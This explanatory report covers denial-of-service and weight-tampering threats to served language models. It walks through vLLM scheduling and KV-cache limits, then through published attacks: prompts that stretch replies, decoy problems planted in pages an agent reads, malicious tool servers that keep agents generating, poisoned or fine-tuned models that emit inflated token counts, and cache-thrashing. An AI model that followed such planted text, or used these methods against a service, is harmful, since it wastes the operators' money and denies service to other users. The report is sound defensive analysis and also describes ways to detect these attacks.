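# Denial-of-service attacks and tamper protection for deployed large language models

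## How a language model is served and what its attackers aim at

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token, often a fragment of a word, at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. To offer a model to other people, an operator copies the weights into the memory of accelerators (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) and opens an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests.

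An attacker can target the machines that run a language model or the model's weights. A denial-of-service attack uses up the machines' capacity until other people get slow answers or none, or until the owner can't afford to keep answering. Tampering changes the weights, so the service keeps running but gives different answers. Security engineers have dealt with overloaded servers and altered files for decades, but language models make both problems more expensive. Research on overloading language models is also new, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) still describes it as an emerging area. A few requests can tie up a costly machine because of how the machine processes them.

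### One request, from the network to the reply

A serving engine is the software that loads a model and answers requests, and vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code from August 2025. A client sends a short web request with the model's name, the prompt and settings such as the maximum number of tokens to return. The API server, the part of the engine that faces the network, splits the prompt into tokens and picks one of the running copies of the model to handle it. For each copy, vLLM multiplies the number of waiting requests by four and adds the number already running, then picks the copy with the lowest total.

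The request joins that copy's queue, which handles requests in order of arrival unless the operator has set priorities. A request for output in a fixed format must also wait for a third-party library to compile the format into a grammar.

From then on the engine works in steps. In each step a scheduler selects requests, the model runs once, and the engine adds the new tokens to their answers and checks whether any answer is complete. A request's first run is its prefill, in which the model processes all the tokens of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Arithmetic is the main limit on prefill speed. Every later run is a decode step, which processes only the newest token and produces one more. Decoding needs little arithmetic, but the accelerator must reread all the weights from its memory for each step, so memory speed is the limit. A very long prompt could occupy a whole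 step by itself, so vLLM can split its prefill into chunks and spread them over several steps.

An answer normally ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, which it learned in training to put after a finished answer. The engine also stops at a length limit, set by the request or by the model's own maximum, and at any stop text the client has specified. It then frees the request's memory and sends the reply with a count of the tokens used. (Many services stream the tokens to the user as they appear.) When the engine admits a request, it cannot determine when the end-of-sequence token will come. A ten-word question may lead to an answer of ten words or thirty thousand.

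Each step reads all the weights regardless of how many requests take part, so running many requests together is more efficient. Gordic notes that computing ten tokens in a step can take about as long as computing one. Beyond a certain batch size, step time grows roughly in proportion to the batch. With fixed batches, short answers have to wait for the longest answer in the group. Modern engines use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch at each step, so a new request can immediately replace a finished one.

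Operators use two figures to measure the delay users experience. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from the submission of a request to the first token of the answer, including the wait in the queue and the prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time for each token after the first. If the first token takes half a second and each later one 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 25 seconds, nearly all of it decoding. The two figures can change independently. A long queue raises TTFT for new requests, while slower steps raise TPOT for every request already in the batch.

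### The memory that fills up

The scarce thing on most servers is accelerator memory, because of the way the model looks back at earlier text. For every token, each layer of the network computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the keys of all the tokens before it and mixes their values according to how well they match. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the engine stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache. It holds the prompt and the answer so far, for every request in progress, and its size per token follows from the shape of the model:

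bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector.

Qwen3-8B is a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Its published configuration file lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and a number format of 2 bytes. Caching the keys and values for one token therefore takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, although a four-letter token crosses the network as only four bytes. The figure would be four times as high if the model's 32 attention heads did not share keys and values in groups of four.

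Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, ran the model under vLLM on a single Nvidia L40S, which has 48 GB of memory, and let vLLM use 90% of that, about 43 GB. Qwen's published files for the base version of the model total 16.4 GB, which leaves about 27 GB, enough to cache roughly 180,000 tokens. The real number is a little lower because the computation also needs working memory. vLLM does a trial run at start-up to find out how much cache will fit.

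Memory for 180,000 tokens is enough for 180 ordinary conversations of a thousand tokens each. But the model accepts up to 40,960 tokens per request, counting both prompt and answer, and a request of that length takes up about 6 GB, so only four fit on the card at once.

Wang and colleagues assume prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a customer could buy enough tokens to fill the card's memory once for between 9 and 27 cents. An attacker would have to keep buying, because the memory is freed as requests finish, and a large service has far more than one card. Even so, the sums are small compared with the price of the hardware.

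vLLM hands out the cache in blocks, each with room for 16 tokens by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens gets two. Running requests come first and take new blocks as their answers grow. What's left goes to the queue. If a new request needs more blocks than are free, it waits. If a running request needs one and there are none, the engine can preempt another request, which means that it takes back that request's blocks and sets it aside. When the set-aside request gets its turn again, the engine must recompute the keys and values for its prompt and for everything it had already written. Older versions of vLLM could also copy the blocks out to the computer's ordinary memory and back. Either way the machine spends time on work that yields no new tokens, and Wang and colleagues built an attack around this, Fill and Squeeze, which first fills the cache and then provokes one preemption after another.

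When two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the blocks it computed for the first one. This prefix caching is on by default, so repeated long prompts take little compute to process. It does not speed up decoding, and an attacker can defeat it by starting every prompt differently.

### The path of the weights

A model's publisher uploads its weights as files to a repository such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The operator's machine downloads the files and keeps them on a disk or on network storage. At start-up, the engine reads the weights into host memory, the computer's ordinary memory, and copies them from there into accelerator memory, where they stay until the engine shuts down, perhaps weeks later.

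Someone can alter a model's weights at any stage from the repository to accelerator memory. Whoever controls the publisher's account can replace the files in the repository. The commands that Qwen publishes for starting a server name the model but not a specific version, so a new machine that runs them gets whatever files are under that name that day. Anyone with permission to write to the operator's disk can replace the files there. A program with administrator's rights on the host can change the copy in host memory during loading. In accelerator memory, the risk is a bit flip, in which a stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, sometimes because an attacker has caused it from a neighbouring program.

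The small files stored with the weights need the same care as the weights. For example, Qwen's configuration file sets the ID of the end-of-sequence token. An engine with the wrong ID would not stop at the end of an answer and would keep generating until it reached the length limit.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, treats changes to a live model as a separate threat. Its page *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends mostly traditional protections for stored weights: access control, checksums that reveal a changed file, and encryption. It also recommends trusted execution environments, areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator is not supposed to read or change. The page warns that an attacker can also change the model's answers without touching the weights, by interfering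 with text on its way into or out of the model.

No single check covers the whole route. A signature on the model's files lets an operator confirm, before loading, that they are the files the publisher released, but it cannot detect a bit that flips a week later. The copy in accelerator memory matters most, since every decode step for every user reads it. Large services run several copies. In one layout that Gordic describes, two eight-GPU machines run four engines in total, and each engine spreads one copy of the model over four GPUs. A fault in one copy would then affect only the requests that the load balancer sends there, perhaps a quarter of the traffic, and an operator who tested the service with a few questions might well miss it.

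### What an attack costs its victim

Loss of availability is the easiest to see. TTFT climbs, requests time out, and users complain within minutes.

An attack can cost an application's owner money without disrupting the service. If the owner rents the model from a provider and pays by the token, every unwanted request adds to the bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this kind of attack denial of wallet. An operator with a fixed set of its own GPUs is less exposed because those machines cost about the same busy or idle, so a flood of requests causes a queue instead. Many operators add machines automatically when demand rises, which OWASP recommends as a protection against overload. This keeps the service available, but the owner pays for the attacker's traffic, and the bill can keep growing unless there is a spending limit.

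A loss of weight integrity means that the weights in use are no longer the ones the owner approved. The content of the model's answers changes, perhaps for all prompts or only for certain ones. Speed and cost may look normal, and the graphs that reveal the other two losses do not reveal this one.

Attackers can also breach a model's confidentiality by stealing its weights or imitating it, which can help them cause the other harms. According to OWASP's guidance on running systems, an attacker with a stolen copy can experiment on it without rate limits or monitoring, then use what worked against the real service.

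### The attackers

How much damage a person can do depends on what they can reach, and most attackers can reach only the endpoint.

An anonymous user needs only the address of a server that accepts requests without a key. Operators can easily set up such a server by accident. For example, one of Qwen's sample commands for SGLang makes the server listen on all of the machine's network connections, and the accompanying sample request has no key. This is convenient on a private machine, but on a public one it lets anyone send requests.

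Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary paying customer of a shared service who cannot see the memory inside it. They point out that such an attack is worthwhile only when the damage exceeds the price of the tokens, which is why researchers so often look for cheap requests that do a lot of damage.

That calculation does not apply to an attacker with a stolen key, because someone else pays. A stolen key with administrator rights is even more dangerous. OWASP's *LLM04*, an entry in its first list of risks for language-model applications, describes an incident at the software company Sourcegraph in which an attacker used a leaked administrator token to change the limits on how many requests the service would accept.

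Many applications let a model read web pages, e-mails or documents, so an attacker can also write a text that makes the model do far more work than its user asked for, without ever contacting the service. In an example from the same OWASP entry, a tool gathering information for a harmless question reads a passage on a web page that leads it to request many more pages. Checking keys doesn't help, because the request comes from a genuine user with a valid key.

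The remaining attackers have closer access to the hardware or the files. A co-tenant rents another part of the same physical machine. Customers who share an endpoint are also called tenants, but they are a different group. Shared hardware may let a co-tenant disturb its neighbour's memory, or learn something about the neighbour's model from timing and power use. An insider, such as an employee who runs the storage or the deployment system, can replace the weights directly. For a company that runs its model in someone else's data centre, the data centre's staff are insiders too, and trusted execution environments exist largely for this case.

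The last attacker is the malicious publisher, who controls the files before anyone downloads them. SC Media, reporting on OWASP's latest guidance, lists third-party models, training data and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) among the components that attackers could poison, tamper with or replace. Signatures are weak protection against a malicious publisher because they identify who signed the files and confirm that nobody has changed them since, but a dishonest publisher can sign a bad model.

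### From "model denial of service" to "unbounded consumption"

Security teams in this field usually consult OWASP's lists, where the place of resource exhaustion has changed with each edition. The first edition ranked it fourth, under the name Model Denial of Service. That entry dealt mainly with slower service and higher costs caused by floods of requests and by inputs that fill or exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The list ranked model theft separately, in tenth place.

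The 2025 edition renamed the risk Unbounded Consumption and put it tenth. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a security vendor's guide, describes the change as an expansion of the old guidance. The new entry includes denial of wallet as a named attack. It also covers copying a model with large numbers of queries, on the reasoning that all of these attacks need an application that lets people run the model as much as they like. That reasoning holds for floods and for copying through the endpoint, but it fits less well with a single malformed request that crashes a server, since such a request consumes very little.

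Unbounded Consumption rose to sixth place in the third edition, which OWASP (2026) dates 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's account, says that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry and quotes OWASP's new wording: "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". OWASP lists crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as the routes, and these correspond closely to the customer, the thief of a key and the author of content. According to Invicti, the cost of one crafted input is multiplied by reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and by models connected to outside tools.

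The idea is older than language models. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for products that let an attacker consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving they have permission. The 2026 wording puts language models back into this class of flaw, with an unusually large gap between the attacker's work and the resources the operator uses.

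The new edition was also the first to use records of real incidents, as earlier rankings rested on practitioners' judgement. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and based a quarter of the ranking on this data and three quarters on a vote by practitioners. In OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, described this as testing the community's expertise against the evidence.

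OWASP attributed the move from tenth to sixth to the resources and costs involved in dealing with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), so the move should not be read as a count of attacks. The sharp disagreements between vote and data that Invicti singles out concern two other risks, prompt injection (text that makes a model depart from its instructions) and misinformation, so the vote probably accounts for most of this rise. The databases mostly record software flaws, and a company that receives an inflated bill has little reason to file it there, so they are likely to miss much of the denial of wallet.

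## Making a model generate far more tokens than the task needs

To make a language model do a lot of work, an attacker has to make it generate a long reply. Each token takes one decode step, so a reply ten times as long needs roughly ten times as many steps. Generation stops only when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length cap.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including the end-of-sequence token. Suppose for simplicity that this token has the same probability h at every step, and that the cap is B tokens. The average length of the reply is then

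average length = (1 − (1 − h)^B) / h

If a model has a 1 in 400 chance, h, of ending its reply at each token, and replies are capped at 16,384 tokens, they average 400 tokens. An attacker who lowers h to 1 in 10,000 raises the average to about 8,100 tokens, or to only about 970 if the cap is 1,024. In real models h varies, since the end-of-sequence token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and likely after a finished answer, but published results depend on caps in much the same way. They also depend on the length of the model's normal answer, because researchers usually report the length of the attacked reply as a multiple of it.

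Researchers have made models write longer replies through crafted prompts, through documents and tools that a model reads while working for another user, and through changes to the model's training.

### Crafted prompts

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. A genetic algorithm can find them by repeatedly keeping and recombining the inputs that use the most. The original attack suited translation models, which have separate parts for reading and writing. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *ThinkTrap* (2025) that it does not transfer well to today's chat models, which lack that division.

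*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that directly targets the end-of-sequence token. The attacker searches for a prompt that makes this token's probability small at every position of the reply. This requires a copy of the model's weights, which the attacker uses to compute gradients. The gradients show how swapping one prompt token for another would change the probabilities, so the attacker can improve the prompt swap by swap. The resulting prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words.

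Later tests of Engorgio on newer models gave modest results. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 ordinary questions, and the average reply shrank from 326 tokens to 265. A filter for improbable text flagged every prompt. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported replies 1.2 to 3.6 times the normal length from three reasoning models on three sets of maths questions. Both teams were presenting their own attacks and had little reason to tune Engorgio carefully.

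Customers of a commercial service cannot compute the model's gradients and usually cannot see token probabilities, but ThinkTrap needs only the length of the reply. Searching word by word would be impractical, because a small change of wording can change a reply completely and the number of possible prompts is enormous. ThinkTrap therefore searches over a short list of numbers. A fixed random matrix expands the list into a prompt in the numerical space where a model represents words, and the program picks the nearest real tokens from a public model's vocabulary. It sends the prompt, scores it only by the number of tokens in the reply, and draws its next candidates from around those that produced the longest replies.

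In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues ran ThinkTrap's search against eight models through a public routing service, among them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI o4 model and DeepSeek R1. Prompts were 20 tokens long and replies were capped at 4,096. The search found prompts that reached the cap on all eight models. For four of them, including Gemini and DeepSeek R1, it needed a budget of only 10,000 output tokens, which cost about $0.10 for Gemini and $0.02 for DeepSeek. The o4 model took up to 100,000 tokens, or $0.44. They report that ThinkTrap beat four other black-box methods on every model except Meta's small Llama 3.2, where sponge examples did better on very low budgets.

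A budget of 10,000 tokens allows one reply at the cap and fewer than 6,000 tokens of failed attempts, so the search on those four models must have been short. A 4,096-token reply is also not especially long for a reasoning model. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the open model QwQ-32B averaged 3,956 tokens on ordinary maths problems without any attack. The commercial results show that a short search can find a 20-token prompt that fills a 4,096-token allowance, but not how long the replies to the same prompts would be under the much larger caps that reasoning services now need.

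The prompts also transfer poorly. Li and colleagues found prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. These prompts drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models and mostly failed on unrelated models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data, which suggests that the weakness comes from the retraining and not from the Llama design. An attacker would probably have to search for new prompts for each new model.

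Li and colleagues also attacked their own servers. In their introduction, they describe sending five crafted requests a minute to a service running on 16 Huawei Ascend accelerators. This raised response latency by up to 100 times, cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and in extreme cases made the service fail completely. They give no other figures for that test. Their detailed measurements come from a smaller machine with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti consumer cards, which ran the retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama and received ten crafted prompts a minute with a cap of 32,768 tokens. They estimate that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. After the eightieth prompt, memory ran out and requests began to fail.

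That smaller machine was so weak that ten ordinary answers a minute would probably have overloaded it too. When the researchers capped replies at 256 tokens, ten requests a minute came to at most 43 tokens a second, and the server still slowed down. Only a cap of 128 kept it steady. The machine also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models, rather than a serving engine such as vLLM, whose scheduler and memory management largely determine how much one user's long replies delay everyone else.

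#### A measure for over-long replies

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, proposed a benchmark for attacks of this kind. Its main measure is the over-generation factor:

over-generation factor = tokens in the reply / tokens in the model's context window

A model with a 4,096-token window that writes 8,192 tokens has a factor of 2. The benchmark includes two attacks that use only the model's replies and knowledge of how it splits text into tokens. EOGen evolves prompts of three to seven English words. RL-GOAL is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens.

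EOGen did well on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an average factor of 1.39 against 0.27 for ordinary instructions. On the other two models it did about as well as prompts of a few random words, scoring 0.47 against 0.42 on Llama-2-7B and 0.49 against 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions, so they may produce long replies whatever the prompt. RL-GOAL was stronger, raising Phi-3-mini's factor from 0.66 to 2.70, and 46% of the replies reached the cap of 16,384 tokens. Llama-2-13B-chat, which is trained for conversation, reached only 0.50 and never hit the cap.

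Both tests capped replies at four times the models' 4,096-token window, so no reply could score above 4. Many real servers have a lower limit. An engine like vLLM ends a request when the prompt and reply together reach the model's maximum length, which keeps the factor below 1. Manu and colleagues could exceed 1 because they called the models directly through a software library. The factor is also less useful for models with large windows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, so a wasteful reply of 15,000 tokens has a factor of only 0.015. For such models, it is more useful to compare the reply's token count with the normal length for the same question.

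#### Chatter Attack

Miao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are unstable because they try to steer thousands of tokens at once. A model picks its tokens partly at random, and one unexpected token can make the reply diverge from what the attacker planned. Their Chatter Attack tries to control only the first few words, by searching for a 20-token prefix that makes a reasoning model open its reply with a short expression of doubt. The model then tends to keep questioning itself.

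With access to the weights, the search also optimizes for two other goals. One is to make the model pay more attention to the doubtful opening whenever it later writes a word such as "wait" or "however". The other is to keep its predictions uncertain, since uncertainty normally falls as a model settles on an answer. On grade-school maths problems, replies averaged about 8,100 tokens with the doubtful opening alone and about 13,300 with all three goals. A second version, which works without the weights, uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next prefix to try.

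Miao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the expected length of a reply. Their proof includes the formula at the start of this section, with h as the highest probability that the end-of-sequence token can have once the doubtful phrase is in place. Their argument that the search leads to a low h relies on assumptions about how attention affects stopping, so the experiments are better evidence.

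| Model | Questions | Normal reply (tokens) | Under attack (tokens) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Grade-school maths | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Competition maths | 1,271 | 9,578 | 7.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Grade-school maths | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Grade-school maths | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | Grade-school maths | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
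| DeepSeek-R1 | Grade-school maths | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grade-school maths | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |

The first four rows come from open models with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The most striking result, 31.5 times, could not have exceeded 38.7 under that cap, and it comes from the smallest model on easy questions with short normal answers. For o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the researchers reused prefixes from smaller open models, and the effect shrank to about double or less. Searching for prefixes directly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked better. On that model, the harder benchmark gave the smaller multiple but far more extra tokens, about 7,300 per question against 2,600, and the operator pays for the extra tokens.

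A Chatter Attack is easy for users to notice. Accuracy on the first row's questions fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because many replies reached the cap before giving an answer. The lost accuracy hardly matters to an attacker who pays for the requests and only wants to waste the operator's computing capacity. Miao and colleagues found that halving the cap to 8,192 tokens weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it, and they concede that it works less well on models that don't reason at length.

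### Content the model reads

An attacker can also make a model generate extra tokens when it answers other people's requests. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hide a decoy problem, unrelated to the user's question, in text that an application will fetch, such as a web page. The problem needs many steps to solve. The model works through it in its reasoning, which many applications do not show, and then answers the question as usual. The user sees a correct answer, perhaps after a delay, and whoever pays for the tokens also pays for the ones used on the decoy.

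The attack multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 46 on SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, and by up to 27 on FreshQA, which asks about current facts. The maximum was 12 on MuSR, whose stories require several steps of deduction, and 12.7 for coding agents. Easy questions again seem to allow larger multiples because the model would normally reason so little about them. Miao and colleagues found much smaller increases when they tested OverThink-style decoys on three open reasoning models. The most effective variant made gpt-oss-20b's replies about seven times as long on one set of maths questions, while some variants shortened replies.

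Kumar and colleagues assumed that the model would read the poisoned text. *CODE* (2026) extends the idea to the document collections that many applications search before answering. The attacker plants text there that is designed both to be retrieved and to trigger excessive reasoning.

A cap on the number of tokens in each reply limits all of these attacks, because hidden reasoning counts as output. It gives less protection to an agent, a model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, because each turn is a new reply with its own cap. If the cap is M tokens and the agent takes n turns, it can write up to n × M tokens for one user request. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this multiplication.

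The attacker runs a tool server that the agent already uses through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The attacker keeps the tool's name and changes only its instructions and progress messages, which lead the agent to believe that the job has many stages and that each call must include a long list. The server returns the correct result only at the last stage. A search program rewrites the messages to find versions that make the agent generate the most tokens while still completing the task.

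Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulated agent with a cap of 16,384 tokens per turn. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, which normally used 87 output tokens per request and used 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. Llama-3.3-70B went from 260 to 81,830, and the smallest increase was more than 65-fold. The agent still completed its tasks, so the user would notice little except the delay. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 96.2% of requests under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. The multiples are so large partly because the researchers chose requests that normally need a single tool and few tokens, but tens of thousands of tokens is still a lot for a one-line answer.

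Agents also pay for what they read. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each turn, including every earlier tool result. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, show how the bill grows. If the first prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens and the agent calls the model N times, the total input is

total input = N × P + (N × (N − 1) / 2) × T

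With P at 2,000 and T at 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens. A hundred calls process 5.15 million, about 79 times as many for ten times the calls. At $0.50 per million input tokens, the cost rises from about 3 cents to $2.58. A malicious tool therefore runs up the bill by keeping the agent going, because each new result adds to the cost immediately and again at every later turn.

In 243 test runs across six model families, the largest total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. Cost rose less steeply, with the most expensive attack session at $3.40 at list prices and no normal session above $0.025. Zhang and colleagues then reran tasks with different ways of handling old tool results, counting providers' discounts on repeated input. Keeping the full results raised the average cost by 21% to 36%. Deleting them saved money, but only 2 in 12 tasks that needed the history succeeded,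 compared with 10 or 11 in 12 when the results were compressed.

They also cite Clawdrain, an attack that used a malicious add-on for the agent program OpenClaw and a real commercial model. It raised token use six- or seven-fold. This is far below 658-fold, but probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect from an agent doing ordinary work.

### Altered training

Whoever controls a model's training can change when it stops writing, and flipping bits in accelerator memory can have a similar effect. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) took the role of someone who contributes data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They added one poisoned example with a highly repetitive answer to the data for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the fine-tuned models received similar requests,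 they wrote up to 16,384 tokens, the most either could return in one reply. Their performance on clean requests hardly changed.

With more than one poisoned example, those based on repetition, recursion or counting drove replies to the cap, but those based on long articles or source code did not. A model apparently needs a regular pattern that it can continue without end. This makes the attack easy to spot. Wang and colleagues retested the repetition version in 2026 and got 6.3 times the normal number of tokens, but a check for repeated phrases flagged every reply. The attack also works only when someone sends the right kind of request. When such requests made up 10% of traffic, total tokens rose by half.

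Wang and colleagues designed FragToken, published in September 2026, to avoid both weaknesses by making the model generate the same text in more tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains pieces of different sizes, so a common word may exist as one token, as two halves and as separate letters. The tokenizer uses fixed rules to convert a text into exactly one sequence of tokens, normally a short one. It joins the pieces to convert tokens back into text, so many sequences produce identical text. Models are trained on the short sequences and almost always generate them, but the engine also allows longer ones.

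In this scenario the attacker is a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company and returns it with its tokenizer unchanged. The obvious method is to train the model to write everything in the smallest possible tokens. This raised the token count of Llama-3.1-8B 4.1 times, but a client would notice the loss of quality, because the model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%, and its score on grade-school maths fell from 84.5% to 58.0%.

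FragToken breaks up the text less and in a way that is easier to learn. The contractor first collects the model's own answers, so that fine-tuning does not also have to teach new content. A program splits them into the smallest pieces and then rejoins some, in the order the tokenizer builds words, until each answer is roughly the intended length. Answers that can be split further keep more pieces, up to a limit. The contractor then trains the model on these longer sequences.

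Wang and colleagues measure the effect by dividing the number of tokens the model wrote by the number the tokenizer would use for the same text. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the ratio was 1.99 for OLMo-2-7B, 2.09 for Falcon3-7B, 2.23 for Yi-1.5-9B and 2.46 for Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the original on three of the models and rose on OLMo-2. Results were weaker in maths, where the ratio was between 1.47 and 1.95 and Llama's score still fell by six points. All four models are small, and larger ones might respond differently.

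On 50 ordinary questions, the altered model produced 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were about 10% shorter. Every request requires the extra computation, so the attacker never has to contact the service again. An output cap does not eliminate the extra computation, and it harms users, because an answer that normally takes 1,500 tokens would reach this test's 2,048-token cap before it was complete. Combining FragToken with a request for a wordy answer produced replies averaging 2,020 tokens, so the cap probably reduced the measured effect.

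An operator that charges a flat subscription pays for the extra computation itself, while one that charges by the output token passes much of the cost on to its customers, who would pay more than double for the same text. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors that look for strange prompts or repetitive replies, but these flagged FragToken no more often than the original model. A simpler test is to run the reply's text back through the tokenizer and divide the number of tokens the model generated by the new count. The unaltered models had a ratio of 1.00 on every benchmark, so a model with a consistent ratio of 2 would be easy to spot.

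## Blocking other users through the shared scheduler and memory

A long reply uses the operator's computing time, but it does not necessarily slow other users down. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues (not the team behind FragToken) ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM on a single L40S card with 16 requests in progress. Half to three quarters of the requests were hostile prompts from LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users' replies took only 3% to 5.7% longer. Their time to first token hardly changed, and their time per output token rose slightly.

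### Why long replies alone do little harm

Continuous batching protects the other users. A hostile request takes one place in the running batch and may keep it for a long time, but ordinary requests can still enter and leave through the other places. If the batch has B places, Wang and colleagues estimate the extra wait that one hostile request causes for a newcomer as

extra wait ≈ prefill time of the hostile request / B

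With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, this is about 6 milliseconds. The formula does not include the length of the hostile reply.

The estimate assumes that the KV cache has free blocks and the server has spare computing capacity. The experiment easily met both conditions. When the researchers ran 16 simultaneous requests in a related test, the cache was never more than about 9% full. Hostile requests also replaced ordinary ones instead of adding to them, so a queue was unlikely to form.

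The small rise in TPOT instead occurs because the accelerator reads the cached keys and values of every running request at each decode step, and long replies give it more to read. Wang and colleagues timed individual GPU operations and found that attention, which reads the cache, slowed as the cache grew, while operations such as normalization did not.

This delay is too small to deny anyone service, but it reveals how full the cache is. With four or more requests running, cache use explained over 95% of the variation in the time between tokens. A customer who streams a reply can measure that time without any access to the server.

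### Fill and Squeeze

Fill and Squeeze uses up the free cache that protects other users. The attacker first sends prompts that produce replies of several thousand tokens. Each reply takes new cache blocks as it grows and releases none until it ends, so the cache fills up.

vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that does not fit. Suppose 100 blocks are free, enough for 1,600 tokens. The first request in the queue has a prompt of 3,000 tokens and needs 188 blocks. Behind it are twenty short requests that need 10 blocks each. Ten of them would fit at once, but all twenty have to wait until the first one gets in. This is head-of-line blocking. Splitting a long prefill into chunks does not prevent it, because the chunks reduce the time that a prompt occupies the processor and not the memory it needs.

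Once the cache is nearly full, the attacker switches to prompts that draw replies of about 500 tokens. These replies push memory use over the limit, and vLLM has to preempt a running request. It normally picks the one it admitted most recently, discards its cache blocks and puts it at the front of the waiting queue. A preempted request with 8,000 tokens needs 500 blocks to resume, so it can hold up every request behind it. When it resumes, the cache is full again, and the next small request can cause another preemption. The server is now thrashing, spending much of its time redoing work.

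The cost of each recovery depends on the length of the preempted request. If L is its number of tokens, counting the prompt and the reply so far, then

recovery time by recomputation = prefill time for L tokens

recovery time by swapping = L × cache bytes per token / link speed

Swapping, the older method, copies the blocks to host memory and back, so the amount of data moved grows in proportion to L. Recomputation takes up to the order of L² operations, because attention compares each token with all earlier tokens.

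An attacker who adds δ tokens to a nearly full cache pays only for those tokens, so the ratio of the server's recovery work to the attacker's cost grows at least in proportion to L/δ, where L is the length of the preempted request in tokens. If 16 extra tokens, enough to fill one more block, force the server to preempt an 8,000-token request, it must process 500 times as many tokens as the attacker bought.

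That ratio overstates the attacker's advantage because it leaves out the cost of filling the cache and keeping it full as replies finish. The L² term is also an upper bound. Part of the prefill work grows only linearly with L, and for Qwen3-8B the linear part is larger up to roughly 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues note that faster attention code and prefix caching further reduce the actual recovery time.

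Timing matters because an attacker who sends too much has their own requests preempted. Wang and colleagues used a rented copy of the same model and hardware to train a small classifier that estimates cache use from the time between tokens. It picked the correct usage band out of ten 87% of the time. On a commercial deployment of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, a version trained on that system's own data was right 77% of the time, and 68% when a load balancer spread the requests over two copies. The researchers did not attack the commercial system.

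### Measured slowdowns

The paper's abstract and introduction give an average TTFT slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. Its results section gives slowdowns of 75 and 742 times compared with no attack, for two of the models. The measured averages in the table are a better guide. They come from vLLM on one L40S card, with ordinary traffic arriving at random intervals. ExtendAttack, like LoopLLM, lengthens replies. Wang and colleagues used it alone and as a source of prompts for Fill and Squeeze, which also works with plain requests for long answers. Each cell shows the average TTFT in seconds and the average TPOT in milliseconds.

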